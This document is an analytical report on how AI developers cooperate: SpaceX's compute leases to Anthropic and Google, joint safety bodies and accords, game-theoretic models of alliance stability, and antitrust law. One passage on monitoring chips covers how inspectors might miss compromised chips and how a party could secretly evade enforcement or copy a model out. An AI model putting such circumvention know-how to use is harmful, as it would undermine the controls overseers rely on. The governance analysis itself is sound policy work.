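AI developers share compute mostly by renting it from one another in two-party deals, and the best-documented leases let either side leave on 90 days' notice. Their joint safety efforts either involve only a few companies or require little of the participants. None of these safety arrangements has a publicly announced penalty for leaving.

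### SpaceX's leases

The best-documented leases come from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also owns the Grok chatbot's developer, xAI. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent machines at its Colossus and Colossus II data centres to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the price at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with lower payments in the first two months.

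The two companies soon changed these terms. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what SpaceX told the US securities regulator in June with what Anthropic told it in October. The table shows both sets of terms and SpaceX's other known leases.

| Customer | What it rents | Monthly payment | Term | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (June terms) | About 325,000 Nvidia chips | $1.25 billion | To May 2029 | 90 days' notice after the first three months |
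| Anthropic (October terms) | A larger amount of capacity | About $3.1 billion once all of it is delivered | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice, from January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for another |
| Google | About 110,000 Nvidia chips | $920 million | October 2026 to June 2029 | 90 days' notice |
| Reflection AI | Computing capacity | $150 million | Through 2029 | Probably similar |
| Unnamed customer | Computing capacity | $1.11 billion | From December 2026 | Probably similar |

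The figures for Google's payments come from SpaceX's filings, which Reuters reported and 虎嗅网, a Chinese business news site, then relayed in *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议，年化收入达260亿美元* (2026). Cape Fear Advisors, in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, adds that Google's contract has the same notice period as Anthropic's. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*, reported the smaller lease to Reflection AI, another AI developer.

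SpaceX's finance chief announced the $1.11 billion deal without naming the customer, according to The News International's *SpaceX landed its fourth billion-dollar AI customer* (2026). The customer could already be in the table, so the payments could overlap with those listed there. The exit terms in the last two rows are inferred from SpaceX's August report to investors, which describes 90 days' notice after an initial period as the company's general practice.

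In September, Reuters saw a document that put the maximum value of the Anthropic lease at $84.5 billion (IT之家, *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除*, 2026). By late October, the maximum had risen to $120.5 billion.

These totals overstate how much the companies have promised each other. Once the initial periods end, either side can leave with 90 days' notice, so each can then count on only about three more months. At $3.1 billion a month, that is $9.3 billion, or 8% of the maximum.

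A lease like this is closer to 1&1's roaming agreement with Telefónica in Germany than to a joint network, because the two sides have no shared equipment to divide up.

### Why SpaceX wanted a short contract

SpaceX itself asked for the short term. Musk said he thought the company "might need the compute back at some point", according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. He added that SpaceX might renew the lease at a lower, equal or higher price, or let it end. Any developer that depends on a rival's machines risks losing access to them or paying more to keep it.

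SpaceX also used the notice period to argue that it did not have to publish the Anthropic agreements. US companies must publish any contract on which their business substantially depends. Cape Fear Advisors found that SpaceX told the regulator the agreements did not qualify because either party could leave on 90 days' notice "without adverse contractual consequences", and because such compute was scarce enough that other customers would readily take the capacity.

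By the third quarter of 2026, one customer supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue, or about $5 billion. Bloomberg later reported that this customer was Anthropic. SpaceX could probably find other customers for the machines, but it would struggle to replace a third of its revenue in 90 days without lowering the price.

The longer initial periods in the October terms suggest that both companies wanted more certainty. Under the June terms, either could have left by early November 2026. Under the October terms, the earliest exits are in April and May 2027.

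### Why SpaceX rents to its rivals

SpaceX first leased out Colossus because it had trouble using the data centre itself. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites Bloomberg's finding that delays in the connection to two other sites, more than 10 miles away, had made Colossus hard to use for Grok. The data centre also had an ageing network and a mix of chip generations. Renting creates the largest gain in cases like this, where the owner struggles to use machines that the renter, here Anthropic, can use productively.

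Musk has since given a broader reason. In November 2026 the New York Times reported that he had told employees that SpaceX was behind Anthropic and OpenAI in AI development, and that it would earn more by renting out compute than by using all of it for its own products. IT之家's *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (2026), which relays the report, adds that in August Musk briefly renamed an internal group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete". Some engineers had to justify their use of chips every week.

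Musk also told staff that the money each chip earns matters more than a model's test scores, according to Faisal (2026) in *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI*. By then, rentals brought in more than half of SpaceX's revenue, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *'Sell compute because we can’t compete'*.

Musk's reasoning fits a two-player game. Suppose a month's use of the machines is worth x to SpaceX and a larger amount, y, to Anthropic. Any rent between x and y leaves both companies better off than no deal, so the deal is in the core. If Grok falls further behind, x drops, and SpaceX has more reason to rent the machines out.

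A second customer narrows the range of possible rents. If Google would pay z for the same machines, SpaceX can refuse any rent below z, even if z is well above what it could earn with Grok. SpaceX's claim that it could easily find other customers suggests that z is high.

Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of y. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, calculated that in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion and spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure. That is about $1.72 of revenue for every dollar spent on compute and infrastructure, down from about $2.07 the quarter before. These are averages, and the last chips Anthropic rented were probably worth less to it. Anthropic also had other costs, and made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter.

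Anthropic blamed the fall partly on $5 billion of compute under short-term contracts, which it said cost significantly more than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. The higher price may reflect the seller's bargaining power, the value of being able to leave early, or both, but the accounts don't show which.

The price per chip also differs between the leases. Under the June terms, Anthropic paid about $3,850 a month per chip, while Google's contract works out to about $8,360. The linear production model gives every unit of a resource the same shadow price, but only if the units are interchangeable. Anthropic's lease included the older mix of chips at Colossus, and Google's payment also covers related computing resources, so the difference is not evidence against the model.

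### A reported breach between landlord and tenant

虎嗅网 also reported that xAI had spent months training its own coding model on Claude's outputs, a practice called distillation. Anthropic cut off xAI's access, but its engineers reportedly continued through personal accounts and an intermediary called Blackbox AI. The latest reported use was in mid-May 2026, after Anthropic announced the lease on 6 May.

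The evidence for this is weaker than for the lease terms, which both companies gave to a regulator. Musk has publicly acknowledged that xAI used OpenAI's models to some extent to train Grok, and said the practice was common in the industry, but he did not say how much xAI had used Anthropic's.

If the report is accurate, Anthropic had a reason to stop working with SpaceX but instead rented far more compute from it. One explanation is that Anthropic needed the compute too badly to give it up as a punishment. The threat of ending a partnership deters cheating only when the injured partner can do without the partnership. Anthropic could instead punish xAI by blocking its access to Claude, which did Anthropic little harm but was apparently easy to evade.

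### Suppliers that are also investors and competitors

Anthropic has similar but more complicated relationships with its three main cloud suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three sell it compute, compete with it, use its models and have invested in it. Anthropic has warned investors that the suppliers could put their own computing needs first, or learn enough about its business to compete with it more effectively, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

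The investments reduce the first danger, because a supplier that owns part of Anthropic lowers the value of its own shares if it withholds compute and Anthropic falls behind. The supplier also receives part of any profit from Anthropic's models, whereas SpaceX receives a flat monthly rent. In the training-run game, a partner whose compute others could replace earns only the market rent. SpaceX's contract fits that result, but the cloud companies can get more because they supply money as well as compute.

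Anthropic has also made it easier to leave any one supplier. It spent years building software that distributes its work among several types of chip from different providers. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, it has begun leasing dedicated data centres, with rent of $125.2 billion over five years. Anthropic is paying to depend less on its competitors, unlike mobile operators that take down their own masts and come to depend more on their partners.

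Cape Fear Advisors expects the SpaceX lease to be the first that Anthropic gives up, because it is expensive and easy to cancel. Anthropic has said it intends to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity, but much of that capacity depends on other companies to finance and build it. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments are conditional or can be terminated, and it expects to pay nearly all of this after September 2027. If the long-term capacity is late, Anthropic may have to keep renting from SpaceX.

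Meta, which develops its own language models, could become another supplier. In July 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta and Anthropic were discussing a data center lease worth $10 billion over two years. Anthropic wanted an option to cancel early, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic, Meta reportedly discussing $10B data center leasing deal* (2026). The talks were at an early stage and could have fallen through. Three months later, Forlini's account of Anthropic's main compute suppliers included SpaceX but not Meta.

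### Pools of public compute

Governments run true pools of compute for researchers. The EU and participating countries jointly buy supercomputers through a body called EuroHPC. EuroHPC allocates half of the computing time on one of these, LUMI in Finland, and the countries that helped pay for it share the other half in proportion to their contributions.

This rule in effect charges every country the same price per hour of computing. If the cost of the machine rises in proportion to its size, no group of countries could get more computing for its money by leaving. If larger machines cost less per hour of computing, a group that left would get less for its money. The countries also don't sell competing products made with LUMI, so one country's use of its share does little harm to the others.

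In 2024, the US National Science Foundation started a pilot of a National AI Research Resource. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and other companies agreed to contribute. They provide academic researchers with compute, access to models or other help, but don't draw on one another's contributions. The pilot is therefore closer to a joint donation than to the pools in Owen's model, where members share what they produce.

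### Joint tests and shared warnings

Safety agreements differ from the leases in that developers seldom pay one another. The table lists the main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Developers | What they share or promise | Who pays | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint evaluation, 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic | One round of tests on each other's models | Each company, for its own tests | None announced |
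| Frontier Model Forum, since 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI | Safety research and information about threats | Members | None announced |
| Project Glasswing, 2026 | Anthropic, with Google, Microsoft and others | Access to a model that finds software flaws | Largely Anthropic at first | None announced |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI, planned | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Standards for tests, incident reports and auditors | Probably the industry | Undecided |
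| White House Accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls and audits | Each company, for its own controls | None |

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models. Each relaxed some of the safeguards around its models so that the other could complete the tests. Both published their findings in August, and neither promised to repeat the tests.

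A few weeks before publication, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety evaluations. The two companies could therefore keep cooperating on tests during a commercial dispute. This was easier because the exchange was small and each side received something at about the same time, so neither had to trust the other to return a favour years later.

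Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In 2025 the forum's members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the forum to share information about attempts to distil their models.

Warnings about distillation are easier to share than most safety information. Someone blocked by one developer may try another, so each developer can use what the others have found. The forum can also keep the warnings from outsiders, which gives members a reason to stay. In the model of a testing programme, member-only benefits like this can enlarge a stable group. But the warnings protect the developers' commercial property more than they protect the public, so sharing them may do little to make developers test more thoroughly.

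Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, depends on one member, Anthropic itself. The company gave selected organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, so they could repair their own software first. It also offered up to $100 million of free use. The first partners included Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Nvidia, but not OpenAI.

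Only Anthropic could supply this model, so the core would allow it to keep almost all of the gain, but it gave away much of the access. It may have expected to gain reputation and future customers, or wanted to prevent attacks that would have harmed it too. The game of a training run with one indispensable member leaves out both motives. Glasswing also ties each partner to Anthropic much more than to the other partners, so it would probably survive the departure of any member except Anthropic.

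### A standards body with three founders

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning a more ambitious organization, an AI standards body. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July 2026 called for a US body to test the most powerful systems before release. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), Hassabis expected the industry to provide most of the money, because the body would need skilled staff and enough compute for large-scale tests. Its members would share both compute and safety testing, since they would pay for a common stock of testing compute.

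*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report on the plan from the news site The Information. The three companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies had not said how it would enforce these standards.

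They modelled the plan on FINRA, the organization through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA can fine or expel its members, and a broker that leaves loses much of its business because US law requires most firms that trade securities for the public to belong. But a developer could leave the proposed authority and go on selling its models.

The companies had first wanted federal oversight, according to Stan, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Without federal oversight, the authority would have to depend on benefits such as a certificate that customers value. The standard model predicts at most three members if there are no such benefits.

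Some competitors fear exclusion more than free riding. The head of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety and questioned who would write the rules. If customers or governments began to require certification from the authority, its founders could write standards that suited large companies or refuse to admit smaller developers.

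OpenAI says it is working with Anthropic and Google on AI safety and does not think the three companies need an exemption from antitrust law to do so, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). OpenAI's policy chief compared the work to cooperation among airlines.

### The White House accord

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Five of the companies are best known as developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The sixth, Nvidia, mainly makes chips. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

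The companies promised four layers of oversight, including internal controls, audits and supervision by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The audits would be both internal and external, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

The accord is voluntary, and Gan notes that it sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that the accord does not rule out later legislation. Open Magazine reports that the White House was considering giving it legal force.

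The agreement resembles those environmental treaties that attract many members by requiring little of them. Each company can meet many of its promises through its own procedures, whatever the others do, and none has to delay a model. A company would gain little by withdrawing and would offend the White House.

Audits could still reduce the danger if they led developers to do more safety research. In Gan's main scenario, requiring every developer to raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute would lower the probability of catastrophe in the race from 75% to 54%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower the probability to 4%. But the accord sets no minimum for safety research, so it could reduce the danger by much less.

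### Evaluators that work for several developers

Developers can share some testing expertise through outside evaluators without joining a coalition. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a non-profit organization that measures what AI models can do, would have access similar to its employees' access. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto them. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other evaluators. The evaluators can publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

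METR can apply what it learns about testing at one company to its work at another, as long as it keeps each company's secrets. Each developer needs an agreement only with METR, and the developers don't have to divide any costs among themselves, just as when they rent compute instead of pooling it.

METR's assessments could make a testing programme's certificate less valuable to its members. But METR can also observe several developers, which makes secret cheating harder. A developer can still end its own arrangement, and its rivals have not agreed to respond if it does.

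### How well the pattern fits the predictions

The leases fit the prediction that developers can get the gains from sharing chips and power through rental contracts. But they are weak evidence for the core in particular, because any theory in which companies rent out machines that others can use more profitably would also predict them. A stronger test would be three or more developers trying to build a training cluster together. Theory predicts that they would struggle if any two of them could build it without the rest, but none of the deals described here puts developers in that position.

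The safety arrangements also broadly fit the prediction. The plan with the most demanding aims has three founders, while the forum and the accord have six members each and impose lighter duties. But the number three may be a coincidence, because the prediction of three members assumes identical developers, and these developers differ. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already work together on distillation, and they are among the developers with the strongest models, so they have the most to protect and test.

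The planned authority also has no rules yet that members could break. If it adopts burdensome standards and several more large developers join without receiving much in return, the simple treaty model will have failed. But if they join because governments require its certificate, their membership will be weak evidence about voluntary cooperation.

Nobody can yet judge how stable the largest lease is either. Anthropic and SpaceX are still in the initial periods of their October agreements, and neither can give notice under the first of them until January 2027, so the lease's survival so far is no evidence that both would choose to stay. Its growth from $1.25 billion to $3.1 billion a month is better evidence, because both companies agreed to the increase when they could have kept the original terms.

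## What could make an alliance among AI developers hold?

The right remedy depends on why an alliance fails. A subsidy can hold together a compute-sharing alliance that has no stable way to divide its benefits, but it won't stop a member from cheating in secret. Reserving benefits for members or barring outsiders from a market makes free riding less attractive, but cartels also use these methods, and US antitrust law may prohibit them.

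### Paying for stability

If no division of the gains satisfies every group of members, an outsider can offer enough extra money to make one possible, paid only if the whole alliance stays together. Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues (2009), in *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games*, call the smallest such payment the cost of stability. Formally, it is the smallest Δ ≥ 0 for which some division of v(N) + Δ gives the members of every coalition S at least v(S) in total.

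Suppose any two of three developers can complete a training run worth 1, and all three together also earn 1. A pair has no reason to leave if it receives at least 1 by staying. Satisfying every pair takes at least 1.5 in total, or 0.5 for each developer, so the core is empty, as it was for the three operators with half-full networks. The cost of stability, which is the subsidy needed to keep every pair from leaving, is therefore 0.5.

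Bachrach and colleagues give a formula for players of equal size. If a run worth 1 needs any s of n developers, the cost of stability is n/s − 1. With five developers, it is about 0.67 if the run needs three, 0.25 if it needs four and zero if it needs all five. The cost is higher when members are easier to replace, because more of the smaller groups could complete the run on their own.

A government might not want to pay the subsidy. In the three-developer game, a pair can complete the same run without it, so the 0.5 adds no output. Paying would make sense only if the government wanted all three in the alliance for another reason, such as applying the same safety rules to each. The subsidy is more worthwhile in the earlier game, where the pairs were worth 6, 5 and 4 and all three together were worth 7. There, a payment of 0.5 keeps all three in the alliance, which earns 1 more than the best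 pair.

Governments could pay through grants of time on public supercomputers, or by buying AI services from developers that belong to the alliance. Only the profit from a contract counts as a subsidy, so one that pays 5 and costs 4.5 to fulfil provides 0.5. The subsidy must depend on everyone staying. If the government offered 0.5 to any group that cooperated, each pair would be worth 1.5, and all three together would need 2.25 to keep any pair from leaving but have only 1.5.

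The payer also has to know what each group could earn by leaving, and developers have a reason to exaggerate that amount. If they convinced a government that each pair could earn 1.2, the government would pay 0.8 instead of 0.5.

A charge for leaving can replace the subsidy. If any pair had to pay one third to leave, it would keep two thirds, the same as two members together get from an equal three-way split of 1. Nobody pays the charge if it works, but the developers have to accept it in advance and somebody has to be able to collect it.

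### Changing what a leaver gets

A subsidy to the group doesn't by itself stop free riding, because a developer that leaves still benefits from the others' safety testing. The table shows how three rules would change a member's choice to stay or leave in the six-developer testing programme described earlier.

| Rule | Payoff from staying | Payoff from leaving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 25.5 |
| Members get a private benefit worth 8 | 26 | 25.5 |
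| Terms bind only if all six belong | 18 | 5.5 |
| Non-members lose a market worth 8 | 18 | 17.5 |

Requiring a minimum number of members takes no resources, unlike the private benefit, which somebody has to supply. If a developer leaves and membership falls below the minimum, the terms no longer bind anyone, all six developers go back to testing for their own benefit, and the one that left gets 5.5. Signing early is also safe, because a developer has no duties until enough others have signed. However, the programme will not grow beyond the minimum. If the terms bind once four developers have signed, a fifth can stay out and get 17.5 instead of the 13.5 it would get by joining. If the terms require all six, any one developer can refuse to sign until the others offer it more.

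Under this rule, the contract requires the remaining members to separate when one leaves, as Chander and Tulkens assumed they would. It has the same weakness as their assumption, because the remaining five would do better to sign a new agreement without the member that left. The rule is more convincing at the start, before anyone has built joint test facilities, than years later.

Barring non-members from a market makes staying out worse without making membership better, so it can push a developer into a programme that harms it. If a small developer loses 8 more from the duties than it gains from the programme, it will still join to keep a market worth 15. The rule also requires an authority that controls the market, as the US government does for its own purchases. Developers that agreed to shut out a rival would face the antitrust problems described below.

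### Deposits and auditors

None of these rules deters a member that stays and secretly cheats, which would gain it 12.5 in the programme of six. Members could each leave a deposit with a third party and lose it if they break the terms. The deposit deters cheating if

(chance of losing it after cheating − chance of losing it while honest) × deposit ≥ gain from cheating.

If half of all cheats lose their deposit and honest members never do, the deposit has to be at least 25. If honest members also have a 10% chance of losing it by mistake, it has to be about 31, and each honest member can expect to lose about 3. Raising the chance of catching a cheat to 90% lowers the necessary deposit to about 16. Improving detection is therefore a better remedy than raising the deposit, because it doesn't make honest developers more reluctant to join.

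Whoever holds the deposits must be able to prove a breach to a standard members will accept. This is fairly easy if the rule is to wait 30 days before releasing a model, but much harder if the rule is to test thoroughly. Deposits therefore suit agreements about dates and published reports better than agreements about effort.

An outside auditor can observe more, but only if it can examine unreleased models, test records and a complete list of the developer's chips. Otherwise, a developer could show the auditor one model and train another elsewhere. Audits also need to be backed by a penalty, because a developer that can cancel the auditor's contract can stop the audit just when it is needed.

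### Chips that reveal or prevent a breach

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a study of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, propose building monitoring into AI chips. A separate processor in a tamper-resistant case would produce checkable statements about what the chip had done or would do. They write about agreements between states, but developers face much the same problem.

In one version of the proposal, the chips only report, so that each side can verify that the other is following the rules. If either side breaks the rules, both abandon them. In the other version, the chips enforce the rules, and no participant could change them alone. For example, the chips might block the training of a model above a certain size unless it had passed safety checks.

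Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two rivals to argue that such agreements could be stable. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side and winning an unrestricted race is worth U. The race ends in catastrophe with probability P, and losing and catastrophe are both worth zero. If the side that defects first wins with probability q, provided there is no catastrophe, neither side gains by defecting when

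U × (1 − P) × q < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and the probability of catastrophe is 10%, the agreement is stable as long as q is below 0.74. Fast detection keeps q close to one half, because the other side soon starts racing too. The threshold depends heavily on the value of winning, and drops to 0.56 if winning is worth 2.

Aarne and Petrie's inequality implies that no head start makes defection worthwhile once the probability of catastrophe, P, exceeds 1 − 1/U, where U is the value of winning. Their paper mistakenly gives the threshold as 1/U. If winning is worth 4, P would have to exceed 75%, not 25%.

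They also acknowledge that states would probably rather lose than suffer a catastrophe. If losing is worth 0.5 instead of zero, the limit on q in their main example falls from 0.74 to 0.61.

The inequality gives less reason to expect an agreement among companies to hold. Suppose three developers share a market equally and the winner of a race would take it all, so that U is 3. With a 10% probability of catastrophe, q must stay below 0.37 for the agreement to hold, barely above the one-third chance each would have in an even race. By Gan's formula for how a lead improves a developer's odds, a head start of just over two months would be enough to break the agreement. If the probability of catastrophe were 75%, as in Gan's main scenario, no head start would make defection worthwhile, provided the others noticed and began racing too.

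Aarne and Petrie think enforcing chips would probably make an agreement less stable than reporting chips would. A participant that secretly found a way around the rules could race while its rivals' chips still restricted them, which would raise q. With reporting chips, the rivals can respond at once. The exception is a breach that could do decisive damage within hours, before anyone could respond.

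Both versions would miss chips that lack the mechanism. Inspectors would need a register of chip factories, powerful chips and data centres, and would have to look for secret stockpiles and check for tampering during and after manufacture. If they examined one finished chip in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 compromised chips. Training a large model illegally would require many compromised chips, but copying a powerful model out of the system might require only one.

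Monitoring a computation cannot detect every breach. Aarne and Petrie note that whether a use is malicious often depends on what somebody does with the results. Similarly, a chip could confirm that a developer ran a particular safety test on a particular model, but not that the test was difficult enough to find a problem.

### An intermediary that charges for deals

Developers may also fail to cooperate because arranging a deal costs more than it brings. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes an intermediary that would pair developers to share compute, data and some research. The intermediary would charge a fee on each deal and spend the money on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. "Pigouvian" refers to the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed taxing activities according to the harm they do to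 others.

Suppose two developers are worth 100 each, and sharing would raise their combined value by 5%, or 10. Finding what each can usefully offer, agreeing on rights and checking compliance would cost them 12, so they don't make a deal. If a specialist intermediary can do this work for a fee of 4, each developer gains 3. Both will take part if the fee is below

- the cost of arranging the deal directly, and
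- the total gain from the deal.

Once they have met, the two could avoid the fee next time and save 2 each. Kapelko's answer is that the intermediary would exclude them from later deals. With one deal per period, and d again standing for today's value of one unit next period, they don't bypass it if

2 < 3 × d/(1 − d),

which holds whenever d is above 0.4. Kapelko expects the condition to hold easily, because a small group of developers can count on many future deals with one another. But the calculation assumes that exclusion costs a developer all its later gains. Two developers that had already learned to work together could continue without the intermediary, and would lose only their deals with others.

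The starting assumption is also doubtful for compute. SpaceX and Anthropic arranged a lease worth more than $1 billion a month without an intermediary. An intermediary would probably be more useful for exchanges of data or research, where each side has to reveal something before the other can tell what it is worth. Kapelko cites Felstead (2025), *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, as an estimate of the cost of direct deals, but that paper surveys antitrust law and does not measure the cost.

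Kapelko warns that the deals can raise the risk of disaster. Developers that pool compute deploy powerful AI sooner, which leaves less time for safety research. The fee should therefore equal the expected damage from the lost time. If the value of AI grows by 20% a year, the deal above brings deployment about six months closer, by Kapelko's approximation. If each year of safety research would lower the probability of disaster by 6.7 percentage points, the deal raises that probability by about 3.3 points. A fee of 4 would then cover the added expected damage if a disaster would do damage worth 120.

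If the damage were more than about 300, the correct fee would exceed the developers' gain of 10, and they wouldn't make the deal. That would be the right outcome, since the deal would do more harm than good, but the intermediary would raise no money for research. In a disaster that destroyed both developers, they would lose 200 before counting harm to anyone else. The mechanism is therefore most likely to pay for itself when the danger is moderate.

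The research it funds may also speed up AI development, because work on understanding and controlling models often makes them more capable. Kapelko proves that if too large a share of the research has this effect, no number of deals will bring safety up to the required level before the leading developer deploys its system. In a stricter version of the model, if the research has any such effect, too many deals backfire. Kapelko proposes funding only projects whose results correlate little with general gains in ability, but for some kinds of research there is no agreed way to measure that correlation.

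### What US antitrust law allows

The main US antitrust statute, the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal "per se", meaning that good intentions are no defence. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The table summarizes Felstead's analysis of what developers might do together.

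| Arrangement | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Testing one another's models | Probably lawful under the rule of reason |
| Sharing test methods and incident reports | Probably lawful |
| Sharing planned prices or release dates | Risky, because it can help companies collude |
| One developer pauses on its own | Lawful, because there is no agreement |
| Developers agree to pause together | May be illegal per se, as a limit on output |
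| All agree with one auditor to pause if any developer's model fails | Uncertain, but with a better chance of a rule-of-reason judgment |
| A law requires the pause | Lawful |

Joint limits on speed would reduce the danger most in Gan's model, but they are also the arrangement most likely to break the law. Felstead thinks most other safety work would survive a legal challenge, but that fear of a lawsuit may still deter companies from trying it.

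Congress has already reduced the antitrust risk for joint research. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must apply the rule of reason to qualifying research ventures, and companies that register their ventures pay only actual damages, rather than triple damages, if they lose. Joint test design would probably qualify, but the act excludes agreements that restrict output. In the Lawfare article *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) proposes amending the act to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and are open to review. Felstead also suggests an exemption for sharing safety information, modelled on a 2015 law that lets companies exchange warnings about cyberattacks.

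The two federal antitrust agencies, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), could act faster by issuing guidance. In December 2024, they withdrew their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. In those guidelines, the agencies promised not to challenge most collaborations with a combined market share of 20% or less, which would hardly have helped the largest AI developers. Companies can also ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter stating whether the department expects to challenge a particular plan.

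Such a letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs, and some have already sued. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for an industry-wide slowdown, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI business publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which made the subscriptions less valuable. By Felstead's analysis, the case should depend on whether the public statements amounted to an agreement or only to similar opinions.

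Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety conversations. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, replied that companies didn't need to wait for one. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller similarly argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

### When a stable alliance is a cartel

An alliance can be stable because it benefits its members at everyone else's expense. Customers are not players in any of the games above, so a division can be in the core even if the members' gains come from higher prices. In the model by Andrews and colleagues, two operators that shared a network more than doubled their prices. The remedies for instability can also help harmful alliances last, because a cartel too needs to monitor its members, punish those that break the agreement and shut out rivals.

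Madhavi Singh argues in ProMarket, a competition-policy site, that Anthropic's early-access scheme, Project Glasswing, could let more than 40 powerful companies align their behaviour while they exchange technical information. Members can also fix their products before their competitors can. Google, for example, can secure its browser first, and CrowdStrike belongs to the project while smaller security companies don't. A court might treat this as a joint refusal to deal with outsiders, which can be illegal per se.

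Singh wants the members to seek a business review letter from the Department of Justice that would restrict what they share, how long their access stays exclusive and what they may use the model for. The department quickly issued such letters during the COVID-19 pandemic to medical suppliers that wanted to work together. The limits Singh proposes would make the project less harmful to competitors, but they would also reduce the private benefit that gives companies a reason to belong.

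Officials have been suspicious of broader requests. AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption that would let them slow development together, and the Trump administration called this "moat-digging", meaning that the companies were protecting themselves from competition (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

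In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of opinions from antitrust experts, most contributors opposed an antitrust exemption, but many thought guidance from the agencies would help. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that courts may weigh safety against lost competition, citing the Supreme Court's 1978 decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids would lead to dangerous work, and the Court rejected that defence.

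If that reading is right, developers could not defend a joint slowdown by showing that it made a catastrophe less likely. They would need Congress to permit or require it. A legal requirement would also bind developers that would otherwise stay out, and leave the terms to someone other than the companies that stand to gain from them.
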